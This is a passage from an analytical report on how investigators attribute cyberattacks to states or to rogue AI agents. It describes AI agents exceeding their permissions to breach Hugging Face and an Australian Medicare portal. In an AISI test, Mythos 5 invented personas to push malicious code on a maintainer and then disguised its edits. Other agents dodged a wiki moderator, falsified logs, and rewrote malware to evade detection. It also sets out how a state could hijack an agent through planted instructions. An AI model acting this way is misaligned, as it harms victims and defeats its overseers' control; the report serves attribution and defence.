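A later case has much better public evidence. On 31 July, Microsoft (2026) reported that since early May intruders had been tampering with guest Wi-Fi at hotels and other venues in several countries. Travellers who connected could see fake update pages that installed spyware, or instructions that tricked them into giving the intruders access to their Microsoft accounts. AI supported a significant portion of the intruders' work.

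Some of the hotel campaign's methods resembled an operation by Forest Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT28, that Microsoft had exposed in April. But Microsoft attributed the campaign to a branch of Midnight Blizzard, which the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR). Microsoft cited similarities to an earlier branch of that group in the methods of phishing and stealing email, the use of messaging apps to deceive people, and the choice of victims.

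Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the same activity from the attackers' side. One operator was a Russian speaker who used the handle "JackPoterz". The group repeatedly targeted Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats, and it stole designs from a maker of drone vision systems. A person still chose whom to attack each time, but when security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the code until the software no longer recognised it.

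The two accounts agree on some small details. For example, Microsoft found spyware disguised as a "Cloud Sync Service", and Anthropic's list of the group's malware includes a program called CloudSyncSvc. But the accounts are not fully independent, because Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, and Anthropic described its own attribution as consistent with public reporting. An imitator could also copy many of the methods, as the experiments with APT profiles suggest. The choice of targets is stronger evidence, because the group spent a lot of effort on Ukrainian officials and drone suppliers, who would interest Russia far more than they would most other attackers.

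Skill was a weak clue to sponsorship in another case from the same report. A group probably based in the Chinese city of Changsha targeted about 50 organisations and scouted government networks in the Middle East, Europe and South-East Asia. It found previously unknown flaws in a major security product and ran 13 AI agents that collected material, including US military and government web pages, on a schedule. Two of its members were undergraduates, and one of them was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company.

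A foreign ministry that saw only the scanning could easily have blamed Chinese intelligence. Anthropic called the operation espionage and said the collected material matched state intelligence priorities, but did not name an agency. The operators carried out hands-on intrusions only against victims inside China, which would be odd for a foreign intelligence service. The operators may have been contractors, or students building a portfolio.

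### A private firm and its government clients

OpenAI was more careful about sponsorship in a report on two propaganda campaigns. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write social media posts in the voices of ordinary Americans. One set of posts blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, and the other attacked American tariffs and technology policy. The company gave separate answers to questions that a public accusation often runs together:

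| Question | Data centre campaign | Tariff campaign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where did the accounts originate? | Likely China | Likely China |
| Who ran them? | Likely a social media team at a private technology company | Not established, though the users' vocabulary suggested China's public security system |
| Who were the clients? | Likely provincial-level governments | Not established |
| Did a government order the campaign? | No finding | No finding |

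The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and hid their location, which anyone could do. The work reports they asked ChatGPT to write and edit are better evidence of who the users were, because a forger would have had to invent an office's paperwork and hope that OpenAI would read it. But even genuine reports don't establish who sponsored the campaign. A firm with provincial clients might run a campaign at a client's request, to impress its clients, or for another customer.

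Coverage blurred these distinctions within days. OpenAI published its findings on 10 June. Two days later, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) used the headline *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, but wrote more cautiously in their first sentence that China was "likely behind" the operation. On 15 June, *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a policy brief from the American think tank FDD, attributed the campaign to operators "working on behalf of Beijing". CyberScoop kept the detail about an unnamed company with regional government contracts. OpenAI had encouraged the simpler version by discussing how such propaganda could help Beijing gain an advantage in AI.

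Hardly anyone had engaged with the posts, so it mattered little in this case whether they were attributed to Beijing or to a private firm with provincial clients. If the operation had been an attack on a power company during a standoff, the attribution could have greatly changed a cabinet's decision.

### What a model's provider can see

When attackers use a commercial model, its provider can see their instructions, the files they upload, when they work, where they connect from and how they pay. Account details can also help identify them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. This helped connect the user to hacking groups that security companies were already tracking.

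But the account holder may not be the attacker. Anthropic found that a French-speaking activist had attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys, the passwords that let software use a model at the owner's expense. The activist's requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a China-linked group that used a relay to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Each provider would see only its share of the requests sent through such a relay and might not know which user had sent them. No provider can see an order that a superior gives in person or over another company's messaging service.

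AI providers cannot monitor attackers who run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on machines outside the providers' control. Google suspects that UNC6508, a China-linked espionage group, installed one in cloud systems it had already broken into, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*. The model's requests never went to an outside company. Because it ran on the victims' computers, they might still recover some of the prompts, but only if the intruders left them there. China's embassy rejected the hacking allegations, according to Morris's *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks*.

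OpenAI says China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises locally run Chinese models, and it could not explain why the people behind the June campaigns chose ChatGPT. Providers' reports may therefore overrepresent contractors and careless operators and omit more disciplined state teams.

Investigators can sometimes tell that a model was involved even without logs. Google had high confidence that criminals used AI to find and exploit a previously unknown software flaw, although it did not think they used its own model, Gemini. Their code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. These clues suggest that a model helped with the code, but they don't show whether a person asked for that help.

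### Whether to expect a sponsor

Investigators could reasonably conclude from these cases that a person is behind every AI attack. In April 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* reported that attacks using AI typically still had a human in the loop. Anthropic found in September that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets and reviewing results, even where agents did nearly everything in between.

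This is probably right about most incidents, but the reports are a biased sample. The companies' threat teams look for customers who misuse models, so they would mostly find human sponsors even if rogue agents were common. They would be less likely to find an agent that strayed during a developer's own tests, as one did in the attack on Hugging Face.

Investigators can use logs to tell whether people directed a particular attack or an AI agent started it on its own. In the GTG-1002 campaign, people entered the targets and approved the break-ins. A rogue agent's logs would instead contain an unrelated task, followed by the agent's own decision to attack somebody. Where a commercial provider hosts the model, investigators should give the logs more weight than the pattern of earlier cases.

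Investigators would need to read the logs from the beginning, though. The Changsha group's agents kept working while their owners were away, and the Russian group had scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access without human involvement. A week of activity with no human messages could therefore come from a rogue agent or from one that a spy had left running. The instructions can also mislead. GTG-1002's operators told Claude that it was testing defences, and an investigator who believed those prompts might have mistaken espionage for an authorised test that had gone wrong.

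Tracing these campaigns is also slow. Anthropic needed ten days to map the extent of GTG-1002 and publicly disclosed it about two months after detecting it. By contrast, SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a criminal campaign that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. A government in a standoff might not even know which provider to ask for records.

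### A state posing as a rogue AI

A state could exploit this uncertainty by passing off its own attack as the work of a rogue AI, and it would not have to fake much. In GTG-1002, a model did most of the work, so much of the evidence on the victims' networks came from an AI. The operators would have needed to hide only their choice of targets and some short reviews.

A state that wanted to pass off a cyberattack as rogue AI activity would be safer blaming somebody else's AI than claiming that one of its own military's agents had escaped, because it could still be legally responsible for what its own agent did. It could use API keys stolen from a foreign software firm to start an agent on a harmless-sounding task, steer it towards a power company, and let investigators trace the attack to the firm.

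Events on Moltbook, a social network supposedly reserved for AI agents, suggest that people can easily pass as autonomous AI. In early 2026 the site advertised 1.5 million agents. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 agents each (Roytburg, 2026). The site had also exposed the agents' access tokens, and anyone with a token could post as that agent or edit its posts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a post.

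The posts fooled even an AI expert, if one participant's account is true. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared a viral post in which agents seemed to be planning a platform that humans could not read. Peter Girnus later claimed to have written it in 20 minutes, Complex reported. *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a magazine article that described even the posts written by bots as "more puppetry than autonomy".

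Investigators with access to logs are much harder to fool than readers of a website. If a firm's agent had really gone rogue, the task that started it should appear in both the firm's records and the model provider's. If an attacker had only stolen the firm's keys, the attacker's activity would appear in the provider's records, but the firm would have no record of the task.

A more ambitious state could hijack the firm's real agent. Anthropic describes Russian-speaking criminals who planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system to extract its credentials. A state that used the same trick to launch an attack would leave matching records at the firm and the provider, and investigators would have to find the planted instruction among all the text the agent had processed. Using an open-weight model would leave no provider records, but the state would then have no independent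 evidence for its story.

The story that an AI acted alone might help the attacker even if it didn't last, because the attacker would gain time if a government's allies spent the first week of a crisis arguing about it.

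## Rogue AI agents in 2026: who was blamed and how they were identified

During 2026, AI agents repeatedly probed or broke into outside systems without being instructed to. These incidents are the best direct test of the claim that investigators would mistake a rogue AI for a hostile state, because the source of most of them has since become public. No victim appears to have publicly blamed a state. But several victims took about three months to learn what had happened, and some noticed nothing until an outsider told them.

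### Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July, according to the timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). They spent the last three days inside parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible, and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI at first saw itself as a possible victim. It says it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

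Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the company's research systems. Staff traced it to a test of hacking ability and began shutting the test down within six hours, but they had no reason yet to connect it with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had left in an account on an outside storage service. Two of these turned out to be ones that Hugging Face's attacker had stolen.

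The matching credentials meant that both companies could be investigating the same intruder. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The storage account was strong evidence, since two unrelated intruders would be unlikely to keep their stolen files in the same place. The server name alone would have been ambiguous, because an attacker who had broken into OpenAI could also have left it. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

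The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier. Without the later attack, OpenAI might have taken much longer to look for stolen credentials.

OpenAI had also missed the significance of earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders linked the scanning to the hacking test and advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal software store, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the public internet the next day.

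The responders in June correctly attributed the scanning to an authorised test, which seems to have reassured them about what the agents were doing. Investigators who correctly identify an AI agent could make the same mistake if they assume that its operator still controls it.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes an even earlier episode. In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that OpenAI agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts by 13 May. The agents had used the accounts to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, apparently looking for weaknesses. OpenAI had already disclosed part of this activity, and neither OpenAI nor the researchers found evidence that it led to the July attack.

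### Whether anyone blamed a state

Nobody appears to have publicly blamed a state between 16 and 21 July. Hugging Face named no country or hacking group. Thailand's cyber agency described the incident as an attack by an automated AI agent in a notice dated 21 July, ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* confirms that Hugging Face had gone public without knowing who was responsible. The police may have privately suspected a state, but no such suspicions have become public.

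Hugging Face noticed the agents (the first of the five links) and seems to have assumed that someone had sent them (the second), since both of its guesses about the attacker's model implied a malicious user. Investigators did not go on to settle on a rival state, which is the third link.

This evidence counts against the claim, but it comes from only five days at a private company in peacetime. No rival state had an obvious reason to attack Hugging Face that week, and nobody was waiting for the company to name a culprit before deciding on a military response. In Solar Sunrise, by contrast, the victim was the Pentagon and war with Iraq seemed close.

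Hugging Face also accepted OpenAI's explanation at once. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. OpenAI was a customer of his company, and the evidence matched its explanation. A rival government offering the same explanation during a standoff could not expect to be believed so readily.

### Spam on a German wiki

DseWiki is a largely dormant German programming wiki that anyone can edit. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, dates the first posts by agents there to 24 May. On 2 June, a moderator noticed the posts and removed them as spam. The agents were using the wiki to swap answers to timed web-research exercises, and in the week from 16 June they made about 13,000 edits.

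Spam was a sensible explanation for piles of links on an abandoned site, but by 19 June there was better reason to doubt it. The agents had noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they started making backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ". Ordinary spam software would be unlikely to adapt to a moderator's habits in this way. Still, a volunteer tidying up a quiet wiki had little reason to investigate, and the posts stopped three days later.

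A group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective recognised the agents through its own search, not because of a complaint. The group had started looking for other agents on the internet after the Hugging Face attack. It asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website an agent with restricted access might still manage to write to, and the suggestions included old wikis. The group published its findings on 4 September, 103 days after the first posts.

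The evidence linking the agents to OpenAI was circumstantial. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that about half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, and that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or systems connected with the company. Ars Technica (2026), in *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, counted 3,700 different names the agents had given themselves. Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses. But as The Next Web pointed out, anyone can name an account after an AI laboratory, and Azure has many other customers. The site found the agents' behaviour more persuasive than their names.

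OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that the company had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

Other researchers soon joined the search. Fortune (2026) reported at least 12 more affected websites within days, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who kept finding new ones. In the case of RubyGems, a public library of software packages, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's staff realised its agents were responsible only after the Nightingale collective had found the activity. If RubyGems had asked OpenAI before then, OpenAI might have honestly but wrongly denied responsibility. Investigators in a crisis should therefore ask AI companies to search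 their logs for specific evidence, and give little weight to general assurances.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident using emails and text messages released to parliament. The agent had first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another government health body. It then retrieved public and non-public data from the portal. The timeline records no alarm at Services Australia, which runs the portal.

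OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of its agents' runs. It did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Security staff found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a vulnerability. The news reached the prime minister's office and the officials responsible for national cyber security nine days after the email.

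When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident on 23 September, he said that the agent had got around blocks that kept refusing its requests. Two days later, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) questioned whether it had needed to. The news investigation examined archived copies of the site and found that its own code directed visitors to an entrance that required no password. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs.

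OpenAI's email, which ABC News later obtained, gives the government's version more support. The company wrote that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, read parts of internal program files, and created a small test file. The open entrance would explain why the agent needed no password, but these actions go beyond visiting a public page. OpenAI also wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

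Everyone knew whose agent it was by the time of this argument. If Services Australia had found the test file itself in June, its staff would have had to decide whether they were looking at an attack without knowing who had left the file. They could easily have suspected a foreign intelligence service, because the intruder had entered a government health system and asked for no money.

### Tracing agents from public records

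Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, traced other attacks without access to OpenAI's logs. Some agents with limited internet access had used free services that open or archive web pages on request. Those services keep records that anyone can search.

The clearest example involves the US Department of Education. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* that agents sent more than 200,000 requests to one of the department's websites on 17 June. The requests included a crude, unsuccessful attempt to make the site's database ignore its normal limits.

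The requests seemed to be meant to answer a question in a public test of web research. The question was which of four southern states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to pupils reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying in 2017–18. More than 10,000 of the requests had a tag beginning with "oai", and almost all of those were for data needed to answer the question.

Anyone could have added the tag, and a state trying to disguise its hackers could also copy a test question. But the question is better evidence than the tag because it explains why an intruder would want such obscure figures. Victims can rarely see what task an agent is working on, but here outsiders could infer it from the requests without the operator's help.

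A single agency looking only at its own records would have had much more trouble identifying the agents. The agents also probed websites of the White House and the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, using aggressive methods that fell short of hacking. During a standoff, security staff at the Department of War could have mistaken that probing for reconnaissance by a rival. Cable and colleagues could see requests to many unrelated sites, which made a military motive much less plausible.

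Canada's national archives received 899 requests in May and June, apparently seeking divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of the requests contained attack code. The methods resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Cable and colleagues did not confidently attribute the requests to OpenAI. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists later cases in which the model and operator are unknown, as well as activity by MiniMax, GLM and Grok models. As more companies' agents behave in similar ways, researchers may find it easier to recognise that an agent was involved than to identify whose it was.

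Some of the activity was older than OpenAI had disclosed. Transluce found strong evidence of hacking attempts as far back as March (Nolan, 2026, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*). It also found activity that continued until at least 16 September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls. OpenAI replied that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing, and that the review would take months.

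Public records also have gaps. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours examining the same wave of activity for the security company Asymmetric Security. They report in *Rogue Agents Investigation* that some of the agents' methods erased records or made them inaccessible, so they could not rule out access to sensitive data.

### A British government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered on 28 July that its own test agents had been targeting real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times, using seven models. It had given the models open internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

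In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. When someone publicly questioned the contribution, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

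Mythos 5's actions resembled the campaign behind the XZ Utils backdoor, which Schneier thought looked like the work of a state. They were less patient and less successful, but Mythos 5 carried them out within four days, to finish an exercise. False identities and social pressure are therefore weaker evidence of a state than they were in 2024.

AISI identified the source quickly because it was monitoring its own network. The agent triggered a security alert by sending data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff already knew that a hacking test was under way, and within an hour they had ended the runs and isolated the machines. The software maintainer had none of this information.

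AISI is part of the British government, so a foreign investigator who traced the agent to its source would have found government computers. Britain would have needed AISI's logs to show that it had not intended the attack, and those logs would have come from the accused state.

### How long identification took

The delays in the table run from the first known activity in each incident.

| Incident | First explanation | What identified the agents | Until the operator knew | Until the victim or public knew |
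| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | Unknown attacker using AI agents | Stolen credentials, a shared storage account and an OpenAI server name | 11 days | 11 days |
| German wiki | Spam | Account names, cloud addresses and behaviour, then OpenAI's confirmation | Unclear | 103 days |
| Medicare portal | None recorded before OpenAI's email | OpenAI's review of its logs | At most 54 days | 83 days |
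| US Department of Education | None recorded | Public records that matched a test question, and "oai" tags | Unclear | 100 days |
| AISI test | Suspicious code from a stranger | AISI's network alert and logs | 3 days | Not published |

The operators found their agents fastest when an alarm went off on their own network. Otherwise, somebody had to search old records, and discovery took months. Such late discoveries may be common. According to Techlore, Anthropic checked its own tests after the Hugging Face attack and found that its models had got into the systems of three companies, two of which did not know until Anthropic told them.

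OpenAI identified its agents' activity much faster when it had a specific lead. It took until August to find the Medicare breach among billions of runs, but it matched its agents to the Hugging Face attack within hours of finding credentials that the two companies could compare. A government that gave AI companies a list of stolen credentials, server names and times of activity could expect a much quicker answer than one that only asked whether any of their agents had misbehaved.

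### What would carry over to a crisis

Identification was easier in these cases than it would be in a standoff. The operators had kept logs, although agents had falsified parts of some that METR and Redwood Research examined. The companies and agencies involved were mostly in friendly countries and could contact one another directly, and no operator had to persuade a hostile government that its evidence was genuine.

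Cooperation was still only partial. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack the day after it found the connection, but took about a month to tell Australia what it knew. American law did not require OpenAI to disclose such incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the European authorities within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed it had received a report about the German wiki, but would not say when.

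Many of the agents also made themselves easy to recognise by putting OpenAI's name on their accounts and tagging their requests. ThePrint compared their noisy attack on Hugging Face to kicking in a front door in broad daylight. A more careful agent might leave much less evidence. Mythos 5, for example, used Tor and false identities. In a crisis, analysts might distrust an agent that named its maker, because a state could use the same label as a disguise.

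Because the harm was limited, nobody had to decide whether to retaliate while the culprit was unknown, so the cases did not test how investigators behave under that pressure. The low stakes also help explain why identification was slow. If an agent had blacked out a city, far more people would have been looking for the source, and they would probably have found it in less than 100 days. But even the 11 days in the Hugging Face case could be too long for a government that expected another attack.

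Investigators may also have mistakenly blamed a state in some cases without anyone correcting them. OpenAI's agents were probing government websites for months before outsiders began searching for the agents. A security team that noticed strange requests in April or June could have attributed them to a known foreign hacking group and ended its investigation. The incident would then be recorded as state activity and be missing from lists of rogue AI incidents. Governments could check by comparing their unexplained or weakly attributed intrusions since March with the records Transluce has published.

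## Disputed incidents in recent great-power tension

The companies that investigated rogue agents in 2026 were mostly on good terms with one another. Governments have struggled more to explain a series of explosions, severed cables, illnesses and drone sightings over the past decade, because the obvious suspects were hostile states and there was little evidence. Nothing suggests that a rogue AI caused any of these incidents, but they show how officials assign blame during a standoff and how long their mistakes can last.

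### The Nord Stream explosions

On 26 September 2022, explosions ruptured three of the four Nord Stream gas pipelines, which run under the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany. Ukraine accused Russia the next day. Ukrainska Pravda's *President’s Office considers leak on gas pipeline a terrorist attack by Russia* (2022) quotes presidential adviser Mykhailo Podolyak as saying that Russia wanted to destabilise Europe's economy and cause panic. Several Western countries also blamed Russia at first, according to ABC News' *A former Ukrainian officer goes on trial over sabotage* (2026), while Russia accused American and British intelligence.

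Russia had invaded Ukraine seven months earlier, so it was a natural suspect, but its government was also the pipelines' majority owner. The Moscow Times (2022) reported that almost all European leaders called the explosions sabotage but were reluctant to name a culprit. OSW (2022), a Polish think tank, noted that Denmark and Sweden would not speculate further. On 27 September, investigators were already considering a Ukrainian or pro-Ukrainian operation as well as a Russian one, according to *Der Tagesspiegel* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2022).

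The case against Russia over the Nord Stream sabotage did not get stronger. *No Conclusive Evidence for Identity of Nord Stream Saboteur* (The Maritime Executive, 2022) reports, citing a *Washington Post* investigation, that by December 2022 investigators had found little to connect the attack with Russia or anyone else. In March 2023, US officials told the *New York Times* that intelligence pointed to a pro-Ukrainian group, though they had no evidence that President Volodymyr Zelensky was involved (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2023).

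German investigators eventually built a case on physical traces and travel records. *StB 60/25* (2025), a Federal Court of Justice (BGH) ruling that kept the main suspect in custody, describes a hired sailing yacht with a crew of seven. The middleman who hired it had asked for a boat without the usual tracking transmitter, and the crew showed Polish border guards forged Bulgarian identity cards. In January 2023, investigators found traces of two military explosives in the yacht's cabin, the same two that laboratories had detected on metal from the blast sites. Polish border records led investigators to a false Ukrainian passport, and an expert matched its photograph to the one in the suspect's real passport.

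The court thought it highly probable that a foreign state had ordered the attack. It cited the type of explosive, the crew's skill, the use of genuine documents with false names, and the political aim of stopping Russian gas. Officials in 2022 had also reasoned that the attack almost certainly required a state's capabilities. They may have been right, but they could not identify the state from capabilities alone, since Russia also had explosives and skilled divers. The passport and border records were much more useful for identifying the state.

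In July 2026, German prosecutors charged Serhii Kuznietsov, a Ukrainian army officer at the time of the Nord Stream attack, and said he had acted on the orders of Ukrainian state authorities, according to *Nord Stream blast ordered by Ukraine, say German prosecutors* (Ford, 2026). *Ukraine denies involvement in Nord Stream blasts* (Taha, 2026) reported that Ukraine denied involvement and proposed a joint investigation with Germany.

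Kuznietsov's trial opened in Hamburg on 14 October. Meduza's *Germany has stood by Ukraine throughout Russia’s invasion* (2026) reports that a verdict could take years and that his lawyers say he was in Ukraine when the bombs went off. On 27 October, the court refused to end the trial, according to ABC News' *German court rejects bid to end Ukrainian ex-officer's trial* (2026). The evidence against Ukraine is far stronger than the early evidence against Russia, but no court has yet tested all of it.

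No government is known to have retaliated against Russia over the explosions, but the case has caused trouble between allies. In October 2025 a Warsaw court refused to send a second suspect to Germany. The judge treated such an attack as justified in a just war and questioned Germany's jurisdiction, without deciding whether the man had taken part. I-CONnect, a law blog, describes how the defence tried to exploit Polish resentment of Germany's support for the pipelines. Croatia arrested the same man in August 2026, and he is fighting extradition.

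### Cables and pipelines in the Baltic

The industry counts roughly 150 to 200 undersea cable faults worldwide in a normal year, mostly accidents involving anchors and fishing gear. After the Nord Stream explosions, though, each new break in the Baltic looked like possible sabotage.

In October 2023, the Balticconnector gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia ruptured, and suspicion quickly fell on Russia. Finnish investigators then found an anchor on the seabed and linked it to the Newnew Polar Bear, a container ship registered in Hong Kong. A Chinese inquiry attributed the damage to a storm, and in 2025 Hong Kong prosecutors charged the ship's captain.

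In November 2024, two data cables broke within about a day of each other. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said almost immediately that nobody believed this was an accident. Investigators suspected the Yi Peng 3, a Chinese cargo ship that had recently left a Russian port and dragged its anchor for a long distance. The ship waited between Denmark and Sweden for a month while governments negotiated. China eventually let European officials board, but only to observe its own inspection, and excluded the Swedish prosecutor leading the criminal case. In April 2025, Sweden's accident investigators concluded that they could not tell whether the crew had dropped the anchor deliberately.

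Finland acted faster on Christmas Day 2024, when the Eagle S, an oil tanker linked to Russia, severed a power cable and several data cables. Police boarded the ship and brought it into Finnish waters. But in October 2025 the Helsinki District Court dismissed the case against three of its officers without deciding whether they had acted deliberately. Demokraatti's *Hovioikeus* (2026) explains that the court thought Finland had no jurisdiction over the ship, which was sailing under the Cook Islands flag outside Finland's territorial waters.

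An appeal court unanimously reversed that decision on 27 August 2026. According to Martin's *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (2026), the court held that the alleged crimes had taken place in Finland because the damage affected the country's power and telecommunications. The case has gone back to the lower court, but the three officers have left the country. Two are Georgian and one is Indian, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026), so their nationalities don't show whether Moscow was involved.

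Finnish prosecutors have since won a different case. A court jailed a cargo ship's Russian captain on 5 November 2026, according to Euronews' *Finnish court jails Russian captain over Baltic Sea cable sabotage* (2026). CircleID's *Finnish Court Jails Two Ship Crew Members for Baltic Sea Cable Damage* reports that a second crew member also received a prison sentence. Courts can convict a crew of damaging a cable without establishing that a government ordered it.

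NATO increased its patrols in the Baltic in January 2025, but no government has used force against Russia or China over the cables.

### The missile at Przewodów

On 15 November 2022, during a heavy Russian attack on Ukraine, a missile killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. A senior American intelligence official told the Associated Press that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. Zelensky called the strike a Russian attack on collective security. Poland is in NATO, so a deliberate strike could have drawn the alliance into the war.

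Poland raised the readiness of some military units and summoned the Russian ambassador. But its foreign ministry said only that the missile was Russian-made, as were many of the missiles in Ukraine's air defences. Within hours, President Joe Biden said the missile's path made a launch from Russia unlikely. The next day, Poland's president and NATO's secretary general said it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile that had gone astray. The Associated Press withdrew its report.

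Zelensky at first insisted that the missile was not Ukrainian, but in 2023 Polish newspapers reported that Polish investigators had concluded it was. Nobody retaliated, although NATO's secretary general said Russia was ultimately responsible because it had started the war.

### Havana syndrome

In late 2016, American officials in Cuba began to report headaches, dizziness and strange noises. By the following autumn, the US government was calling the incidents attacks. It withdrew more than half of its embassy staff and expelled 15 Cuban diplomats, and President Donald Trump said he believed Cuba was responsible. The official reason for the expulsions was Cuba's failure to protect American diplomats, so the US could punish Cuba without showing that an attack had occurred or who was behind it.

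Suspicion later shifted to Russia as officials in other countries reported similar symptoms. More than 1,400 federal officials have now reported them, according to CBS News' *Lawmakers allege federal agencies downplayed medical symptoms of "Havana syndrome"*. In March 2023, most of the intelligence agencies that reviewed the cases judged it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible. In January 2025, five of the seven agencies still thought so, but two had changed their minds. One now saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had used a new weapon on a small number of people. The other saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had developed such a weapon, but doubted that anyone had used it in the reported cases.

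In an interim report published on 8 December 2026, the House Intelligence Committee accused CIA analysts of misrepresenting medical evidence about Havana Syndrome and breaking the intelligence agencies' standards of objectivity. The report did not determine what caused the symptoms or whether a foreign government was responsible, according to *What the House report says about Havana Syndrome* (Silverman, 2026). The committee also criticised researchers at the National Institutes of Health, whose director announced an investigation into the agency's studies.

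The report came from the committee's Republican majority, so political motives may have influenced it (Scribner, 2026, *"Ray guns," Salem witch trials and a mocking happy hour*). Even if all its criticisms are right, they would weaken the case that no foreign state was involved but would not implicate any particular state. A government task force was still investigating in July 2026, with help from a company that tracks mobile phones (Biddle, 2026, *Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies*).

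### Drones over European airports

On 22 September 2025, Copenhagen airport closed for almost four hours after people reported large drones nearby. Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, called it the most serious attack on the country's critical infrastructure so far and said she could not rule out Russia. Over the next few weeks, other reported sightings stopped flights at airports including Munich and Brussels. Russia denied involvement.

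The suspicion was reasonable, because about 20 Russian drones had entered Polish airspace less than two weeks earlier and allied aircraft had shot some of them down. But Poland had wreckage to examine, while the authorities at most of the airports recovered no drone and published no radar track. The Dutch newspaper *Trouw* and the website Dronewatch reviewed about 60 reported incidents around Europe and found no firm evidence of a drone in most of them. Some witnesses had seen stars or ordinary aircraft.

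French forces boarded a tanker that had been near Denmark during some of the drone sightings. Prosecutors accused its captain of refusing to obey orders, not of launching drones. European governments otherwise responded with temporary flight bans and better detection equipment. Some of the sightings may have been of hostile drones, but in many cases investigators never established that there was an intruder.

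### The war on Iran and the outages of November 2026

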